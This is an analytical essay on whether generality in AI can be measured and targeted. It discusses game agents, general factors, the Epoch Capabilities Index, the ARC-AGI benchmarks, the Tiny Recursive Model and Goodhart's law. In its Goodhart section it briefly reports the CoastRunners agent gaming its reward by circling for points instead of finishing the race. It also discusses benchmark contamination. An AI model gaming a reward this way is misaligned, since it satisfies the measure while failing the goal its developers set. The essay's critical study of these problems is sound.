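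Developers can speed up a model in several ways, each with a drawback. The model can reason less, but Astra's results with the Standard harness show how much this may hurt performance when memory is limited. It can choose several actions at once, as NitroGen does, but then it can't react until they are finished. Developers can also pair a slow planner with a fast controller, but the controller needs skills of its own, which may not carry over to a new game.

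Code can serve as the fast controller, because a program can keep running while the model that wrote it works on something else. The program might repeat a digging action until the agent has enough stone, or make the agent retreat as soon as its health falls below a certain level. Luo and colleagues cite *A Team of Gemini 4 Argon Agents Beats Minecraft*, a 2026 paper by Maxence Faldor, Satinder Singh and Roberta Raileanu, in which the agents completed the game in 27 hours through a code interface.

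Completing Minecraft requires a long chain of steps, from gathering wood to preparing for the final fight, so this is impressive evidence of planning over many hours. It is much weaker evidence of learning a new game, because players have written more about Minecraft than about almost any other game, and a pretrained model knows its recipes and monsters before it starts. The 27 hours are within the tens of hours allowed for a skilled person in NYU Tandon's summary, but several agents shared the work, and they didn't have to use a mouse and keyboard.

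### Which claims of failure still hold

"Almost certain failure" is no longer true of unseen games in general. Leading models now finish short, turn-based puzzle games with unstated rules, often in fewer actions than people. The low scores in *GVGAI-LLM* and *AI GameStore* were reasonable evidence when they appeared. But *AI GameStore* came out a month before ARC-AGI-3, when the best model scored 0.50% on that benchmark. Its results are therefore a poor guide to models that now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3. Testing these newer models on the 100 *AI GameStore* games would be one of the most useful experiments available because, unlike the ARC-AGI-3 games, those games came from many designers.

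Togelius and his colleagues' point about memory has held up better. According to NYU Tandon's summary, language models lack a way to accumulate and refine knowledge over long periods of play. Retained context solves this for a puzzle that lasts several hundred frames, but ten hours of a commercial game at 30 frames a second contain more than a million. Even at one frame a second there would be 36,000, and software that condenses this history has to discard details before it is clear which will matter later. A model may discard the location of a locked door in the first hour and need it in the eighth.

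ARC Prize notes that its games have a narrow format, with goals fixed in advance and no random events. A program that reproduces such a game once will keep reproducing it, but this is not true of games with human opponents or chance. Models that reason at length are also still weak at real-time play, and the best evidence of long play comes from a famous game with a helpful interface.

The top-100 test combines all of these difficulties, so a model that overcomes one of them may still fail the test. It might understand a new strategy game but play too slowly, or react quickly in a shooting game but forget what it learned the day before. Togelius and his colleagues doubted that current methods suit the problem. The results on ARC-AGI-3 make that doubt less convincing when it comes to working out the rules, which in 2025 had looked like the hardest part.

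## Whether generality can be measured and made a target

To train for generality, a developer needs a number that rises as a system becomes more general. One candidate is a score on unfamiliar puzzles, such as those in ARC-AGI-3. Psychologists have long used another method, which is to check whether people who score well on one test also tend to score well on many different ones.

### The general factor

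In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on the others. Factor analysis, which he pioneered, summarises such patterns. In its simplest form, it assumes that each person $i$ has one hidden number $g_i$, and that their score on test $j$ is

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the score, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread. The loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on the hidden number, and $e_{ij}$ covers everything else, such as luck and skills that only this test requires. If these leftovers are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. Software estimates the loadings from the correlations, then calculates how much of the variation in scores the hidden number accounts for.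 According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one such general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) applied the method to 23 programs from the 2015 General Video Game AI contest. The programs had played 49 games with five levels each, and the paper treated each level as a separate task, giving 245 tasks. Only 58% of task pairs were positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.106. A single factor accounted for 22% of the variation. The organisers had used unseen games to discourage specialising, but the programs still tended to be good at different games. The better programs were not clearly more general than the rest, though 23 programs are too few to settle this.

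A second experiment shows how a general factor can arise from the scoring. Hernández-Orallo generated 400 random programs that moved along a row of cells containing 0s and 1s and could change those values. The 256 tasks used different rules to update the cells, but all rewarded a program for having 1s nearby. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.125, perhaps because a program that simply wrote 1s did well under many rules. He then reversed the reward for half the tasks and let a new set of programs see their rewards. The average correlation fell to 0.004, and the general factor's share of the variation fell from 16% to 1%.

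### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Language models have a much stronger general factor than those programs. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 within a category. In Krakauer's data, which cover 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, one component accounts for 90% of the variation. (He used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that looks for the weighted total of the tests that captures the most variation.)

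The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale using 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Few models have taken all of them, so the index uses item response theory, a method from education for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares it to chess ratings. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

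$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Suppose a model has a capability of 150, and two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160 and a slope of 0.1 each. The model should score 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one. Software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a score on the index means nothing by itself, but that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the size of a point comes from the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. The index can still rank models and track trends, but it can't show that one model is twice as general as another.

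The formula also assumes that one number per model is enough, and it would produce a number even if that were false. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tested this assumption with principal component analysis and found one large component and a second of borderline significance. The second roughly separates out models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found only one. A single scale is harder to defend when it includes people as well as AI models, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for the models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore estimates four abilities for each test-taker.

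### One factor with many causes

It is tempting to read a strong general factor as evidence of a single faculty that developers could train directly. An invented example shows why this doesn't follow:

| Model | Mathematics | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Small model 1 | 20 | 30 |
| Small model 2 | 30 | 20 |
| Large model 1 | 70 | 80 |
| Large model 2 | 80 | 70 |

Across models, mathematics and vision scores have a correlation of 0.92, and one general factor accounts for 96% of their variation. But among models of the same size, those better at mathematics are worse at vision. Large models might score higher on both because they trained on more mathematics and more pictures. If so, the general factor measures the developer's budget, and extra training in mathematics would not improve vision.

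Real models differ in much the same way. Developers usually increase the number of weights, the amount of data and the computation together, and newer models also benefit from better methods. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed a large public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. The paper's alternative statistical model lets size influence several separate abilities, which determine the scores. This removed the dominant factor and better predicted scores on benchmarks that were not used to fit the model.

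Krakauer adds that models share much of their training text and that companies optimise for well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI points out in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates the correlations. Comparing models from the same period should reduce this inflation. In Krakauer's data, the first component's share fell from 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 64% for those from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. He sees signs of growing specialisation, but the later group has only four models, and some of the benchmarks had become too easy to separate them.

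Training experiments can identify the cause, which correlations across finished models can't. If there is one trainable faculty, improving it with one kind of task should raise scores on very different tasks, even if the model's size stays fixed. The self-play experiments came closest to showing this, since training on poker raised scores in mathematics and science, but much of that gain probably came from drawing out skills the models already had. A developer who targeted the general factor would have no guidance except to do more of whatever already raises all the scores, which is roughly what supporters of scale recommend.

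### Generality as multitask learning

If there is no single faculty to find, a developer can instead aim for good performance on many tasks. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) recommends this for evaluation. It separates three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence: that a system should handle many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent its ability, and that intelligence is a real property that explains the scores. The paper keeps only the first and defines generality as a model's expected score over a task distribution, which is the average objective described earlier.

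One paper compares three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for all three sports. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" and can't find one that suits all three sports. The first engineer's approach shows that a developer can pursue breadth without believing in a general faculty. But that robot was trained for all three sports, so its success doesn't show whether it could play a fourth.

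Dhar and colleagues also recognise that an average score hides where a model fails. They propose sorting tasks by difficulty, measuring how widely the model's successes are spread along that scale, and defining its generality as one divided by that spread. A model that succeeds on easy tasks and fails beyond some difficulty then counts as more general than one with scattered successes. However, this measure would reward failure if it were used as a target. By their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 has a generality of 1.22, which falls to 0.43 if the model improves enough to solve everything up to difficulty 4. The measure is therefore useful only alongside a measure of ability. Hernández-Orallo had already warned that a system that fails at everything is as consistent as one that succeeds at everything.

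Their mathematical argument for multitask evaluation needs correcting too. With $n$ tasks and $m$ examples of each, they show that the gap between a model's measured error and its average error over the whole task distribution is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

where $C$ depends on how flexible the model is (I leave out some smaller terms). They then state a much tighter limit, $\sqrt{C/(nm)}$, which doesn't follow. Take ten tasks with a million examples of each, and set $C$ to 1. The first formula gives 0.32 and the second 0.0003. The first is more believable, because a millionth example of handball reveals nothing about polo. It also makes a better case for variety than the formula they settle on, since only new tasks can reduce the second term. He and colleagues found something similar in training, where new environments helped more than repeated attempts.

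### Several meanings in one word

A developer may also disagree with a colleague about what the tasks should test. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list eight notions of generality that machine learning researchers use. They are:

1. performing a variety of tasks
2. being trainable for any task, as opposed to performing many predefined ones
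3. handling tasks or data absent from training
4. handling many kinds of input and output
5. performing in ways that surprise people
6. pursuing a variety of goals
7. accepting problems in a general language
8. having a general internal representation

A system can satisfy some of these without the others. DreamerV3 can be trained for many tasks, but each trained network handles only one. The General Problem Solver accepted problems in a general language but couldn't learn. A company that announces progress towards "general" AI could be referring to either kind of system.

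Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say researchers build up "generality debt" when they use a tool's supposed flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They want researchers to define specific, measurable properties and then argue that those properties are worth having. They also argue that the field should pursue several specific goals instead of one, in reply to the view that a better definition of artificial general intelligence would solve the problem.

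The objection works against a single score for generality. It works less well against training on a stated family of problems with a stated amount of practice, since that target is already specific. A developer would still have to explain why those problems matter, and couldn't use success on them as evidence for the other seven notions.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The ARC puzzles were an attempt to measure generality with a specific test. François Chollet released the first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

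Chollet designed the set to resist memorisation. Each puzzle has different rules that use only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, and he kept some puzzles private for testing. Large language models did poorly for years, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. The winner of a 2020 contest had reached about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations on grids. Together, the entries to that contest solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, so brute-force search could solve many of them.

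In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC benchmark, and 87.5% with far more computation. OpenAI had included public ARC puzzles in the model's training. By 2026, several models had passed 95%.

In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to resist brute-force search. The puzzles often combine several rules, or change how a rule applies depending on the context. ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. It also began reporting the cost per puzzle, so that readers could tell when a high score had taken an enormous amount of computation. The released version of o3 scored about 3%, and less than a year later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%.

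Some of this progress probably came from better reasoning. But ARC Prize noticed that an earlier Gemini model's reasoning used the benchmark's usual colour code, although the prompt had not mentioned colours or ARC. The model had evidently trained on material about these puzzles. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that ARC's benefits outweigh the harm from the media attention and the race for top scores it encourages.

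### The Tiny Recursive Model

Very small networks then showed how little general ability a respectable ARC score requires. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced the Tiny Recursive Model in *Less is More* (2025). It has about seven million weights and works as follows:

1. The network receives the puzzle grid, a draft answer and a block of numbers that serves as working memory.
2. It updates the working memory several times, then uses it to revise the draft.
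3. It repeats this cycle, up to 16 times in training, and the training compares each new draft with the correct answer.

The training software makes about a thousand variants of each puzzle by changing colours and by rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids. Training includes the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not the answers to the test grids. At test time, the network answers many variants of each puzzle, and the software submits the two most common answers. Jolicoeur-Martineau compared the results with those of much larger models:

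| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, an earlier small network | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |

The small networks' scores come from public test puzzles, while the language models' scores come from hidden ones, so the comparison slightly favours the small networks. ARC Prize tested the Tiny Recursive Model on hidden puzzles and measured scores of about 40% and 6%.

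DeepSeek-R1 has nearly 100,000 times as many weights as the ARC network, and it can write programs, translate and answer questions about history, which the ARC network cannot. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained other networks of the same design to solve sudoku and mazes, with success rates of 87% and 85%. The method therefore carried over to other puzzles, but the trained weights did not.

This is an achievement in learning from little data, and it supports Goldfeder and colleagues' view that a specialist can achieve more with fewer resources. It also gives reason for caution about general factors because, as Hernández-Orallo points out, a correlation between tests depends on both the tests and the population tested. Among large language models, a high ARC score may well go with high scores on other tests, but that inference fails once the population includes small networks trained only for ARC.

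### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, describe it with three quantities:

$$M = G + \xi$$

$M$ is the measured score, $G$ is what the developer wants, and $\xi$ is the difference between them. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle endlessly and collect points instead of finishing the race, so $M$ rose but $G$ did not. With ARC, $G$ is the ability to learn unfamiliar rules, and $\xi$ includes everything that helps only with ARC, such as knowing its colour code or practising on its kinds of symmetry.

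When nobody trains for a test, differences in $\xi$ may be small, so a high score is decent evidence of $G$. Once a score attracts prizes and publicity, developers look for the easiest way to raise it, and training on thousands of similar puzzles is often easier than making a system better at learning in general. The Tiny Recursive Model is an extreme case, in which nearly all of $M$ comes from $\xi$.

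Optimising a measure doesn't always ruin it. Maier and colleagues summarise mathematical results in which the outcome depends on whether extreme values of $G$ or of $\xi$ are more common. Selecting for very high scores continues to help if those scores usually come from $G$, but becomes useless or even harmful if they usually come from $\xi$. The proofs cover particular probability distributions, and an ARC score can't exceed 100%, so the results are only a rough guide here. They do suggest that test designers should try to make general learning the easiest route to a high score. Supporters of scale hope that varied training data will have the same effect.

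Some models that do very well on ARC-AGI-1 also do well on the games in ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that progress on the older puzzles was partly general. But Inkling 2 Small fails on the games despite its high ARC-AGI-1 score, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 no longer shows whether a model can explore.

### Hidden tests, new games and learning speed

Hidden tests stop a system from memorising answers, but developers can still train it on the same kind of problem. The Tiny Recursive Model's score on ARC-AGI-1 fell by only about five points when it was tested on hidden puzzles.

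Repeated use also weakens a hidden test. Suppose a developer has 50 models, each with a 50% chance of solving any puzzle, and tests them all on 100 hidden puzzles. The best will score about 61% on average, through luck alone. If the developer keeps that model and repeats the process with slightly different versions of it, the hidden test gradually becomes part of the training. Organisers can limit the number of submissions or hold back a final set, but they eventually have to replace each set they use.

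Newly generated games, like those in ARC-AGI-3 and *AI GameStore*, make it harder to prepare for particular problems, but a developer who knows the format can still train on similar games. New games also make it harder to compare results from different years. Hernández-Orallo suggests keeping some tasks the same in every edition of a contest, but contestants can then prepare for them. He also recommends starting with a wide range of simple tasks instead of a few hard ones, since researchers who attack a hard problem often produce a specialised system. A wide range would make a narrow trick less useful, though someone would still have to choose the tasks.

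Measuring learning speed comes closer to what Chollet had in mind. A tester could give each system the same ten attempts at a new game and record the score after each one. The choice of score matters because a developer may train for it. If a system is rewarded for improvement between the first and last attempts, it can score higher by playing badly at first. Rewarding the final score avoids this but also rewards what the system knew before the test, which a tester can't subtract without a record of the training data.

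A system can also learn quickly in one family of tasks and slowly elsewhere, as Kirsch and colleagues' image classifier did. A fairer measure of learning speed would need tasks from several designers, with different controls and kinds of rule, and would report the results separately before averaging them. Developers could still train towards each kind of task once they knew it. But they would have to cover more kinds of problem to raise the score, so the easiest way to cheat would at least be closer to the ability the test was meant to measure.
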